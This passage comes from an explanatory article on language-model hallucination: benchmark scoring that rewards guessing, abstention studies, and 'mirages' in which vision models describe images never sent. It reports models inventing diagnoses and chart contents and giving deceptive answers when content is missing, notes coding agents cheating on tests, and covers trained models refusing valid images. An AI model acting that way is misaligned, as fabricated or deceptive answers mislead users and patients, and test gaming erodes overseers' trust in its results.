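Rare facts do not explain every hallucination. The titles of books and articles tend to appear many times, on publishers' pages, in reference lists and on authors' own sites, yet models inventing references has been a prominent problem. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model is at fault here, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Capitals of countries also appear many times, but models rarely get those wrong.

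Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how the share of facts seen only once in training affects hallucination. They trained simple word-pair models, which are small enough to control, on facts about films and varied how often each fact appeared. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The rate could stay below the share of facts seen once because the models also became less calibrated.

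If miscalibration lowers the bound, deliberately miscalibrating a model might reduce hallucination. Miao and Kearns tried this on small transformers trained on invented biographies. In one of them, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucination by roughly 40%, apparently because the model became overconfident in facts it had learned and produced doubtful ones less often. But in two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8% to 10%.

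Other theorists are still working out when such bounds are informative. *Innovation* (2026) examines the 2024 theorem by Kalai and Vempala that the *Nature* article extends. One version of that theorem's bound becomes uninformative once the training set is large enough relative to the number of plausible statements missing from it. A further assumption about the facts' probabilities removes this dependence. The paper also adds new lower bounds.

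### The value of a guess

Scoring also encourages guessing. Under plain accuracy, a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0. A guess with even a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns. Students likewise learn to guess on exams that don't penalize wrong answers.

Now suppose a wrong answer costs L points. If an answer has probability p of being right, then

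expected score = p − L × (1 − p)

This is positive when p exceeds t = L/(1 + L), which Kalai and colleagues call the correctness threshold. The digit reader's penalty of 4 gave a threshold of 0.8. Here is what a guess with a 60% chance of being right earns on average.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score of the guess | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Guess |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Guess |
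| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

Giving one point for a correct answer, t points for an abstention and nothing for a wrong answer creates the same incentive to abstain when the chance of being right is below t. At a threshold of 0.75, abstaining scores 0.75, while a guess with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.6 on average.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even there, "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a fair answer with some false statements earns 5 or 6. On SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, a broken patch and an admission of failure get the same score.

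Tests of two OpenAI models show how misleading accuracy can be. Researchers gave both models SimpleQA, which has 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years a certain Mexican general was vice president. They first asked the questions without mentioning the scoring, then told the models that only correct answers would earn credit.

| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
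| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

In the first comparison, o4-mini gave more right answers than GPT-5-mini, but also nearly four times as many wrong ones. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini on right answers. Its share of right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9, so most of its earlier abstentions had avoided wrong answers.

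### A check that lowered accuracy

In their main experiment, Kalai and colleagues tested whether a developer who looked at test scores would adopt a method that reduces hallucination. They ran SimpleQA on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in February 2026. The method was a consistency check in which each model answered a question twice, then judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, it returned the first answer. Otherwise, it replied "I don't know".

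Each cell in the table gives a model's average score per question, first without the check and then with it. In the last two columns, each question included the scoring rule, a format the researchers call an *open rubric*.

| Model | Rule not stated, L = 0 | Rule not stated, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
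| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column is ordinary accuracy, which the check lowered for all four models. Subtracting the second column from the first gives the error rate. The check cut GPT-5's errors from about 44% of questions to 14%, and Claude's from about 30% to 20%. A developer who ranked versions by accuracy would still have rejected the check. Once the researchers stated the rule, the check raised every model's score, as it also did at penalties of 3 and 9.

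The table supports stating the rule less strongly than it first appears to. At a penalty of 1, the check helped whether or not the models knew about the penalty, so most of the benefit comes from penalizing errors. At a penalty of 0, when the researchers stated the rule, they had the model choose the better of its two answers and never abstain. The small gains in that column therefore don't come from the check that lowered accuracy in the first column. Switching procedures is legitimate, because a developer can do it only if the system knows the rule, but the table doesn't show the same method helping under both kinds of scoring.

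Stating the rule improved the models' own decisions. Without any check, a stated penalty of 1 raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The models also abstained more as the threshold rose, with one exception, but they still didn't abstain nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so answering "I don't know" every time would have scored higher.

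### After pretraining

The theorem does not require a finished chat model to hallucinate, because later training can make δ, the miscalibration term in its bound, large. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood but is badly miscalibrated in this sense. Kalai and colleagues say that a well-trained chat model should also be poorly calibrated in this way. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain.

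Something else must therefore explain why hallucination persists, and Kalai and colleagues blame scoring. Their experiment shows which version of a system a developer would choose based on accuracy, but not that developers have chosen this way or that benchmark scores caused the guessing. Preference training can also make models overconfident, as it did with chat models, so bad benchmarks may not be the only cause.

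Training experiments provide more direct evidence that rewards affect how often a model guesses. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained small models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. With the penalty set to zero, a model working on hard mathematics problems almost never abstained and got 11.4% of them wrong. A penalty of 1 reduced wrong answers to 6.25%, while right answers fell by only about one percentage point, to 87.6%. A penalty of 10 reduced wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model then declined to answer about a third of the problems.

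Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 lowered the model's *coverage*, the share of questions it answers, and increased its *selective accuracy*, its accuracy on those questions, from 88.6% to 95.8%. But too high a penalty can make a model abstain from every question, as happened on logic puzzles with a penalty of 20.

These were mathematics problems and puzzles, not obscure facts, although Mohamadi and colleagues found the same trade-off on medical questions. The results fit the repair test well, because most of the errors went away when they changed only the reward and kept the data the same.

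### Do models respond to a stated penalty?

Retraining a model for each penalty is expensive, but several groups have found that stating the penalty in the prompt usually isn't an adequate substitute. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models of the time about penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, even though more than 10% of their answers were wrong. The team also trained a single model to adapt to whatever penalty the prompt gave, but it responded only weakly.

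*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also varied the penalty for wrong answers up to 100, where answering makes sense only above 99% confidence, but the models' abstention rates barely changed. The researchers then replaced each model's decisions with ones made by applying the threshold to its stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects, this improved the average score of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5-nano rose from −0.69 to almost 0 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But all ten still scored below zero, so always abstaining would have been better. The models' stated confidence was a useful measure of their uncertainty, though too high, and they didn't use it when deciding whether to answer.

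These findings conflict somewhat with the *Nature* experiment, in which models abstained more as the threshold rose. The tasks may explain part of the difference. SimpleQA tests isolated facts, while the other two studies used mathematics, science and medical questions, where a model can usually reach some answer by reasoning. The wording may matter too, because the open rubric gave the threshold as a probability below which the model should abstain.

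Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested that wording on 12 versions of four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a one-line instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without it, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although under the rule a higher threshold should raise it.

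The models were also inconsistent. On average, they made decisions on 13.5% of questions that no fixed set of beliefs could justify, such as declining to answer at a low threshold and answering at a higher one. The worst model did this on 40% of questions. Even when Moon told the models how likely a proposed answer was to be right, their decisions still hardly depended on the threshold.

This result suggests that a high abstention rate does not necessarily reflect good judgement. Most of the change came from telling the models that abstaining was acceptable, much as coding agents cheated less when they had a way to ask for help. However, Moon's models are far smaller than the leading ones, and on a version of SimpleQA they responded less to the threshold than the four models in the *Nature* experiment did.

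Stated penalties also differ from ordinary use because, as Kalai and colleagues concede, users rarely name a confidence threshold. Someone asking about a lift's weight limit needs more caution than someone curious about an acronym, but neither will specify how to penalize a wrong answer. A company that builds a medical or legal product could state a threshold in the system prompt, and this may be the most realistic use of the idea. Sorting answers into right, wrong and abstain is also a simplification. "I'd guess 1847, but check" can be more useful than either a bare date or a refusal, but it doesn't fit well into any of the three categories.

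### What a "hallucination rate" measures

The company Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, runs a benchmark that penalizes wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Models get no search tools. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident and says that abstaining is better than being wrong, but it doesn't set a numerical confidence threshold. Another model marks each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

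The benchmark's net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so it uses a penalty of 1. According to Kalai and colleagues, Anthropic used the same rule in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the technical report that accompanied the model. The benchmark also reports

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gave a wrong answer on the questions it failed to get right, not the share of its answers that are false. The next table compares the two measures. The first four rows come from the original benchmark in November 2025. The last comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision that removed questions most models could answer. We estimated the share of answers that were wrong, along with the hallucination rates of Claude 4.1 Opus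 and Claude Fable 5.2, from the published scores, leaving partially correct answers out of the count of answers given.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Hallucination rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% | 50% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 49% | 46% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 12% | 57% | 13% |

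Claude 4.5 Haiku's hallucination rate was less than a third of GPT-5's because Haiku answered far fewer questions. When either model did answer, it was wrong more than half the time. Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Haiku had, but the answers it gives are much more likely to be correct.

A model can also reach a low hallucination rate by answering few questions correctly and declining most of the others. The lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed on an earlier version of the leaderboard was 1%, for a model with about one billion parameters. Learning new facts can raise the rate. Suppose a model gets 50 questions out of 100 right and 20 wrong, and declines 30. Its hallucination rate is 20/50, or 40%. If it then learns to answer ten of the declined questions correctly, the rate rises to 20/40, or 50%, even though it makes no new mistakes.

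A different weakness of the net score is that a program declining every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the original test. The best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

Models have improved greatly since then. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the revised benchmark with a net score of 67. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. A general instruction in the prompt is enough to make both decline nearly all the questions they can't answer correctly. This is strong evidence that hallucination is not a permanent feature of language models.

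The leading models still make different trade-offs, and the best choice depends on how much harm an error does. Claude Fable 5.2 answers about 12% of all questions incorrectly, and would score roughly 43 at a penalty of 3 and well below zero at a penalty of 9. It might abstain more if the prompt stated those penalties, but the benchmark does not test this.

Leaderboards have also begun to change as Kalai and colleagues wanted. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives AA-Omniscience 15% of the weight in the company's main ranking of models, with 10 points for accuracy and 5 for avoiding hallucination. Most of the other tests in the ranking still give no credit for "I don't know".

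## Questions about images that were never sent

Vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, sometimes receive a question about an image without the image itself, because an upload failed, the user forgot to attach it or another program dropped the file. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found in *Mirage* that leading models often answer anyway. They describe the missing image in detail and may diagnose a disease from it.

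Asadi and colleagues call this a *mirage*. In a mirage, the model invents the input, rather than adding false details to an input it has, as in an ordinary hallucination. A mirage can still contain the right answer. If someone asks whether a chest X-ray shows a rare disease, "no" will usually be correct even if no X-ray was sent, so checking answers for accuracy is a poor way to find mirages.

### Twenty categories and no pictures

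The researchers wrote 200 questions, ten in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, skin lesions, number plates, birds and circuit diagrams. Every question referred to an image, but no image was attached. In the main test the models received no other instructions. GPT-5 then judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty, and a reply that did neither counted as a mirage.

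Models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 produced mirages more than 60% of the time, averaged over the categories. The researchers then told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, an instruction that is common in tests of these models. This raised the mirage rate of most of them to between 90% and 100%, possibly because the instruction implies that there is an image.

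A line giving the attachment count as one also raised the rate sharply, even in the companies' own chat apps. Those apps otherwise detected missing images more often than the interfaces that programmers use.

The replies were as specific as real image descriptions. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and each listed structures as evidence. Gemini 3 Pro gave "BYR 3342" as the number on a Texas licence plate and 98 as the number of people in a crowd.

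### Melanoma without a mole

The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and give a final diagnosis for a skin mole, a heart tracing, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide, without sending any of the images. They made each request 200 times. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but more of the responses named a disease. Many of these diseases were serious, including melanoma, other cancers and a type of heart attack that needs emergency treatment.

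A failed upload could therefore send a healthy person to a cancer clinic. Falsely reassuring someone who is sick is at least as dangerous. When GPT-5 was asked about a chest X-ray that was never sent, it wrote a formal report stating that there was no acute abnormality. Such a report might persuade someone with pneumonia to stay at home.

This experiment is better evidence of what a medical mirage contains than of how often patients would receive one. It tested only one model, which was told that one image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis. That wording pushed the model towards naming a condition.

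### Benchmarks without their images

If models can answer without images, a high score on a test of image reading may not show that they can read images. Asadi and colleagues measured this with

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

Four models answered questions from six popular benchmarks with the same prompts but without the images or video frames. On average, they kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with the visuals. On individual benchmarks they kept 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks at the upper end.

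The next table shows results for three of the models, with the accuracies without images calculated from the paper's counts of correct answers.

| Model | Microscopy, with images | Microscopy, without | Medical exam, with images | Medical exam, without | University subjects, with images | University subjects, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 65.5% | 43.9% | 76.0% | 47.9% |
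| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.2% | 68.0% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 77.8% | 37.9% | 81.0% | 44.6% |

These figures are less dramatic than the averages. Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest of the three with images, kept only about half of its accuracy without them. The paper also states that every model gained less from the images than it had already scored without them, but Gemini 3 Pro's gain was larger than its score without images on both the microscopy and the medical questions.

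Lucky guesses also raise the mirage score. One of the six benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A model that got 80% of them right with images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 62.5%, although it had learned nothing from the text. But luck can't explain all of the results. The microscopy questions have five options, so random guessing would score 20%, less than half of what GPT-5.1 scored without images.

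The researchers trained a small text-only language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large collection of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, the model beat every leading vision-language model in the comparison, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that described what the X-rays supposedly showed, and some were indistinguishable from the benchmark's own.

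The small model had learned which answers tend to go with which wordings, and the held-out questions followed the same patterns, much as the held-out X-rays in the COVID-19 datasets carried the same side markers. The radiologists presumably had not practiced on questions in the benchmark's style. The result is therefore not a fair comparison of medical skill, but it is good evidence that it is possible to pass this test without looking at an X-ray.

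### Why telling a model to guess lowered its score

People who build image benchmarks often try to filter out questions that can be answered without the image. They remove the image, tell a model it is missing and ask for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with removing the image and not telling the model. GPT-5.1 scored lower on three benchmarks when it was told to guess. On the test of university subjects, it scored higher in 23 subject categories when it wasn't told, higher in five when it was told to guess, and the same in two.

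The researchers suggest that the two prompts lead the model to use different information. When the prompt says the image is missing, the model reasons cautiously from the wording of the question. When the prompt doesn't mention this, the model answers as it would in an ordinary test, using patterns in the benchmark that people have trouble spotting. Consistent with this, they also found that naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, probably because its training data included public benchmark questions. A question in its usual form matches that data more closely than one with a notice about a removed image.

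This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect because the researchers did not examine the model's internal workings. The guessing prompt also asked for a written reason, so the prompts differed in more than one way. Whatever the cause, asking models to guess will miss some of the questions they can answer without an image.

### The cost of ignoring an image

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to how these models learn. In training, a model receives an image and a question, and the loss is the usual cross-entropy on the answer. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. Ahmed and colleagues compare the best possible model with the best model that ignores the image completely, and prove that

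extra loss from ignoring the image = H(A given Q) − H(A given Q and V) = I(A; V | Q)

H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the answer is. I(A; V | Q) is conditional mutual information, which measures how much the image reduces that uncertainty for someone who already knows the question.

Suppose the answer is yes or no, the question alone predicts it with probability p, and the image settles it completely. The second entropy is then zero, and the cost of ignoring the image, in bits, is

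−p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

For p = 0.9, this is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or 0.47 bits.

| How often the question alone predicts the answer | Cost of ignoring the image |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 bit |
| 90% | 0.47 bits |
| 99% | 0.08 bits |

If the text alone predicts the answer 99% of the time, reading the image perfectly would lower the loss by only 0.08 bits per question. Reading an X-ray is hard to learn, while the language part of the model is already extensively trained before it receives any images. The model may therefore learn to predict answers from the text instead. Adding more questions of the same kind would not increase the loss per question from ignoring the image.

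This argument has limits, because a saving of 0.47 bits is large enough to affect what a model learns, and the answers to many questions are much harder to predict from the text alone. Across the ten fields that Ahmed and colleagues studied, from radiology to scanned documents, adding the images raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points. A model can't do well in the fields with the largest gains unless it uses the images, so something else must explain why a model that reads images well would still describe one it never received.

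### Inputs that training never included

The second part of the explanation is that every question in the training data comes with the image it is about. The loss is an average over the training examples, so it doesn't depend on how the model responds when the image is missing or wrong. A model could read every real image perfectly and have the lowest possible loss, yet respond to a missing image in any way.

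Ahmed and colleagues propose that the model behaves as if it had replaced the missing image with the images that usually accompany such a question. This could explain the skew towards serious diagnoses. Suppose that 60% of the mole photographs in a model's training data show melanoma, because doctors publish pictures of cancers more often than pictures of harmless moles. A model that averages over those photographs will give melanoma a probability of 60% when it receives no photograph, although the great majority of moles are harmless. But this averaging is an assumption, which the proof doesn't establish.

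Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. The model either answers from the text alone or forms an internal representation of a picture that isn't there and answers from that. They used probes, small classifiers trained on a network's internal values, to look for signs of mirages inside open models. They labelled an answer as mirage-like if the model gave nearly the same answer without the image.

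Given two answers to different phrasings of the same question, a probe identified the mirage-like one with 91.8% accuracy for one model and 77.4% for another. With only a single answer to classify, a simple probe's accuracy was 72.2% and 61.2%, where guessing would give 50%. The signal was strongest in radiology questions with little text, which fits the idea that the models invent pictures, but the researchers leave it to later work to test whether the two kinds of answer have different causes.

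### Which part is the objective and which the data?

By the repair test, answering a question about an image that was never sent is mostly a data mismatch, because someone could add blank and wrong images to the training set, with a refusal as the correct answer, and keep the cross-entropy loss.

Changing either the objective or the training data could fix a model that ignores an image it does have. The objective rewards a right answer equally however the model reached it, so a loss that rewarded the model for distinguishing the right image from others could help without new data. A training set whose questions gave no hint of their answers could also help, because a model that ignored the image would then incur a loss of a full bit on every yes-or-no question.

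Ahmed and colleagues tried both repairs. Their method, TIDE, first changes the objective: the part of the network that connects images to text learns to pick the correct image for each question from five candidates. It then changes the data so that each of 3,000 training questions appears four times: with its own image, a black image, a wrong image from the same field (another X-ray, for example) and a wrong image from a different field. The model is trained to answer normally when the image is correct and to refuse in the other three cases.

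The researchers trained ten open models this way, some more than once, for 15 runs in all. They tested each run on 1,000 new questions, again with one valid image and three invalid ones. Another model judged the replies using a caption of the image actually shown, so a reply that correctly described the wrong image didn't count as a mirage.

The models produced mirages for 45.0% to 88.2% of the invalid images before training and 2.9% to 18.1% afterwards. These figures are probably too high, because people who checked a sample agreed with only about 60% of the judge's mirage verdicts. The next table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs.

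| Input | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Mirages, blank image | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Mirages, wrong image from another field | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Mirages, wrong image from the same field | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Refusals, valid image | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The last row shows the drawback of the repair, which varied from 3.5% to 25.0% between runs that differed only in their random starting point. The lowest mirage rate, 2.9%, came from a run of another model, InternVL3-8B, but that run also refused 44.3% of valid images, and its accuracy on valid images fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. Developers can reduce refusals after training by making the first word of a refusal less likely. In one run of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this cut refusals of valid images from 29.2% to 10.0% but raised the mirage rate from about 6% to about 10%.

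The repair also worked beyond its training data. When the researchers left one field out of training and tested on it, the average mirage rate was 9.0%, compared with 8.5% for a model trained on all ten. On a separate benchmark, mirages fell from 38.0% to 5.2% with almost no change in accuracy. But all these tests used the same kinds of blank or wrong images as the training data, so half-loaded or corrupted files might give different results.

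### Which ingredient mattered

Ahmed and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different mixtures of examples to find out which ones were responsible for the effect. They used only the second stage of TIDE, so the objective was ordinary cross-entropy in every run.

| Training examples | Mirages, all invalid images | Mirages, blank images | Mirages, wrong image from same field | Valid images refused |
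|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44.7% | 72.4% | 37.2% | 1.6% |
| Valid images only | 96.4% | 100% | 93.6% | 0% |
| Valid and blank | 61.1% | 0% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Valid and both kinds of wrong image | 12.8% | 21.8% | 15.0% | 26.4% |
| All four kinds | 6.1% | 0% | 17.0% | 22.2% |
| Valid images, some with unanswerable questions | 77.3% | 91.2% | 72.0% | 0.4% |
| All four, with wrong images chosen at random | 5.8% | 0% | 16.2% | 24.0% |

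Training on valid images alone more than doubled the mirage rate, which fits the argument that ordinary training data cause the problem. But part of that rise may come from the style of the answers. Instructing the original model to answer directly also raised its rate, to 89.9%, perhaps because a short answer leaves no room to mention that the image is missing.

The models learned mainly what they had examples of. Training on blank images eliminated mirages on blank images, but the model still answered questions about wrong images. Teaching the model to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images helped little, so the refusals have to be paired with invalid images. Choosing similar-looking wrong images instead of random ones made no clear difference, nor did using two refusal wordings instead of one.

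The first stage of TIDE, which changes the objective, contributed much less than the second. Used alone, it raised the mirage rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 45.0% to 72.6%, while the second stage alone did about as well as the best full runs in these tests. These results support treating the response to absent images as a data mismatch.

### A theorem about a different loss

Ahmed and colleagues also proved that a suitable loss rules out models that ignore the image. The loss gives each candidate image a score for how much it raises the probability of the correct answer a:

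score of image v = log p(a given q and v) − log p(a given q and no image)

The scores go through a softmax, and the loss is the cross-entropy for picking the correct image out of K candidates. A model that ignores images gives them all the same score, so its loss is log K, the same as picking at random (1.61 for five candidates, using natural logarithms). If the images carry any information about the answers, a model that uses them can get a lower loss, so adding this loss to the usual one penalizes ignoring them.

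However, TIDE uses a different loss from the one in the theorem. Its first stage compares the model's representation of the question with its representations of the images and doesn't use the answer, so the theorem doesn't cover it. When the researchers trained a model on the theorem's loss, mirages stayed near their original level.

In the formula, the term for a missing image is the same for every candidate, so it cancels in the softmax. The loss can therefore reward a model for using the images it has, but can't train it to handle a missing one. The theorem is sound, but TIDE's success is not evidence for it.

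### Checking the image before answering

A separate program can also check the input before the model's answer reaches a user. Ordinary software can detect a missing or completely black image by verifying that a file is attached and that its pixels vary. A real image that doesn't match the question is much harder to catch.

*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for irrelevant images, built around CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP divides an image into small patches and processes them in layers, and the detector compares the patches with the question at every layer. If the image is relevant, the best-matching patches should grow more similar to the question in the later layers. If it isn't, the similarity should stay low or flat. The full version adds a check for blank images, an estimate of whether the image is medical,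 and the vision-language model's own assessment of whether the image fits the question.

The researchers tested 14 models on 19,004 inputs, three-quarters of which had a blank or wrong image. They report mirages as a share of all inputs, so a model that always answered would score 75%. The table converts their figures into shares of the inputs with a blank or wrong image.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Asked to classify the image as well | Full detector |
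|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% | 9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 92% | 16% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 98% | 13% | 9% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 100% | 79% | 8% |

The first column overstates the problem, because it counts any reply without signs of uncertainty, including one that correctly describes the wrong image. The second column shows that asking the stronger models whether the image was related to the question caught most of the invalid inputs, so these models could often recognise a mismatch but didn't mention it unless asked. The question helped much less with weaker models.

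With the detector, all 14 models were at about 8% to 10%. The detector sorted 84.5% to 88.4% of inputs correctly into related, unrelated and blank, and added about 6% to the running time. Its layer-by-layer comparison may be needlessly elaborate, since a plain similarity score from SigLIP, a newer matching network, had an AUROC of 0.908 when combined with the check for blank images, compared with 0.880 for the CLIP version.

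Methods that look for disagreement between repeated answers did badly on these questions. One of them, semantic entropy, had an AUROC of only 0.606. Miah and colleagues point out that the problem is in the input, and that text generated from the question can't supply the missing evidence.

Wrong images from the same field remain hard to detect. On one set of chest X-rays, the CLIP score separated matching from mismatched images no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.497. Some of these cases may be impossible to catch. If a hospital's software attaches the wrong patient's X-ray to the question "Is there fluid around the lungs?", the picture does answer the question, but for a different patient. The two annotators who checked mirage labels for Ahmed and colleagues also struggled with wrong images from the same field, disagreeing about 46 of 140 replies to them, compared with 13 of 140 replies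 to blank images. Checking that patient names and record numbers match would be a better safeguard than any analysis of the picture.

Ahmed and colleagues compared a SigLIP detector with TIDE training on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Both reduced mirages to 6.0%, and both wrongly refused more than a quarter of valid images. The model answered 45.4% of valid questions correctly after training and 38.4% with the detector, because training can improve answers, while a detector can only discard them. However, the detector also works with commercial models that outsiders can't retrain.

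### Removing the image as a test

The simplest way to find out whether a system uses its images is to remove them and see what changes. A team choosing a chest X-ray reader could run its test questions with and without the X-rays and compare the results. If accuracy barely falls without them, the questions are too easy to answer from their text, the model isn't reading the X-rays, or both. Asadi and colleagues' guessing experiment suggests that it is important to leave the rest of the prompt unchanged and not mention that the image is missing.

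They also use the test to clean up benchmarks with a method called B-Clean, which removes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. This left only 23% to 26% of the questions in three benchmarks and changed the models' ranking on two of them. On the microscopy questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%.

That fall exaggerates how badly GPT-5.1 reads images. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on about 49% of questions, so B-Clean removes many sound questions along with the flawed ones. GPT-5.1 got all the remaining questions wrong when it had only the text. If it ignored the images and repeated those answers, it would score zero, not the 20% expected from random guessing. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend using the cleaned scores only to compare the models that took part in the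 cleaning.

A program can run the same comparison while a system is in use, sending each question with and without its image and flagging the answer if the two replies match. Asadi and colleagues report that a system built on comparisons of this kind eliminated mirages in models that read heart images, without reducing diagnostic accuracy. But a match on a single answer is weak evidence that the model ignored the image. A healthy person's X-ray should produce a report of no abnormality, which is also what GPT-5 wrote about an X-ray that didn't exist. Comparing replies across many patients is more informative, because a system that reads X-rays should give different reports for different lungs.

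### What developers report

OpenAI began training against this fault before researchers named it. While training GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI removed images and other important content from users' requests and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete the task. It then tested the model on questions about charts with every chart removed. The older o3 gave deceptive answers 87% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5 Thinking. Asadi and colleagues still measured high mirage rates for GPT-5 on their own questions, possibly because these covered many more kinds of image or because GPT-5 reasoned less in some of the tests.

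The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) splits GPT-5.2's results on the missing-chart test by how strictly the prompt controlled the answer's format.

| Prompt | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Strict format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient format | 34.1% | 54% |

OpenAI attributes part of the rise to prompts such as "Only output an integer". The model had to choose between obeying the format and admitting that the chart was missing, and GPT-5.2 was more likely to obey. The rate also rose with lenient formats, so strict instructions are only part of the cause. The coding agents cheated less once they had an accepted way to stop, and a developer who needs an integer could similarly reserve a value such as −1 for a missing image. Over the same period, deception in ordinary use fell from 7.7% to 1.6%, so a model can become more honest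 overall while getting worse at this task.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a related Anthropic test with 500 prompts that refer to absent attachments or contain unfilled placeholders. Mythos Preview avoided inventing the missing content 93.8% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so 91.8% of the time. Not all of these prompts concern images, so the results aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's.

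Later safety reports give less information about missing images. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) notes that GPT-5.4 was worse at asking for context in health conversations when information might be missing, but its vision section covers only harmful requests. The vision section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise tests whether the model responds safely to disallowed requests that combine text and images. It includes no test with the images removed.

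## Detecting confident errors in use

A hospital can compare an algorithm's scores with health records, and a testing team can withhold images from a model, but someone reading an answer on a phone can't do either. To catch a confident error at that point, software has to find some sign of it in the answer or in how the model produced it.

### Apple's on-device model

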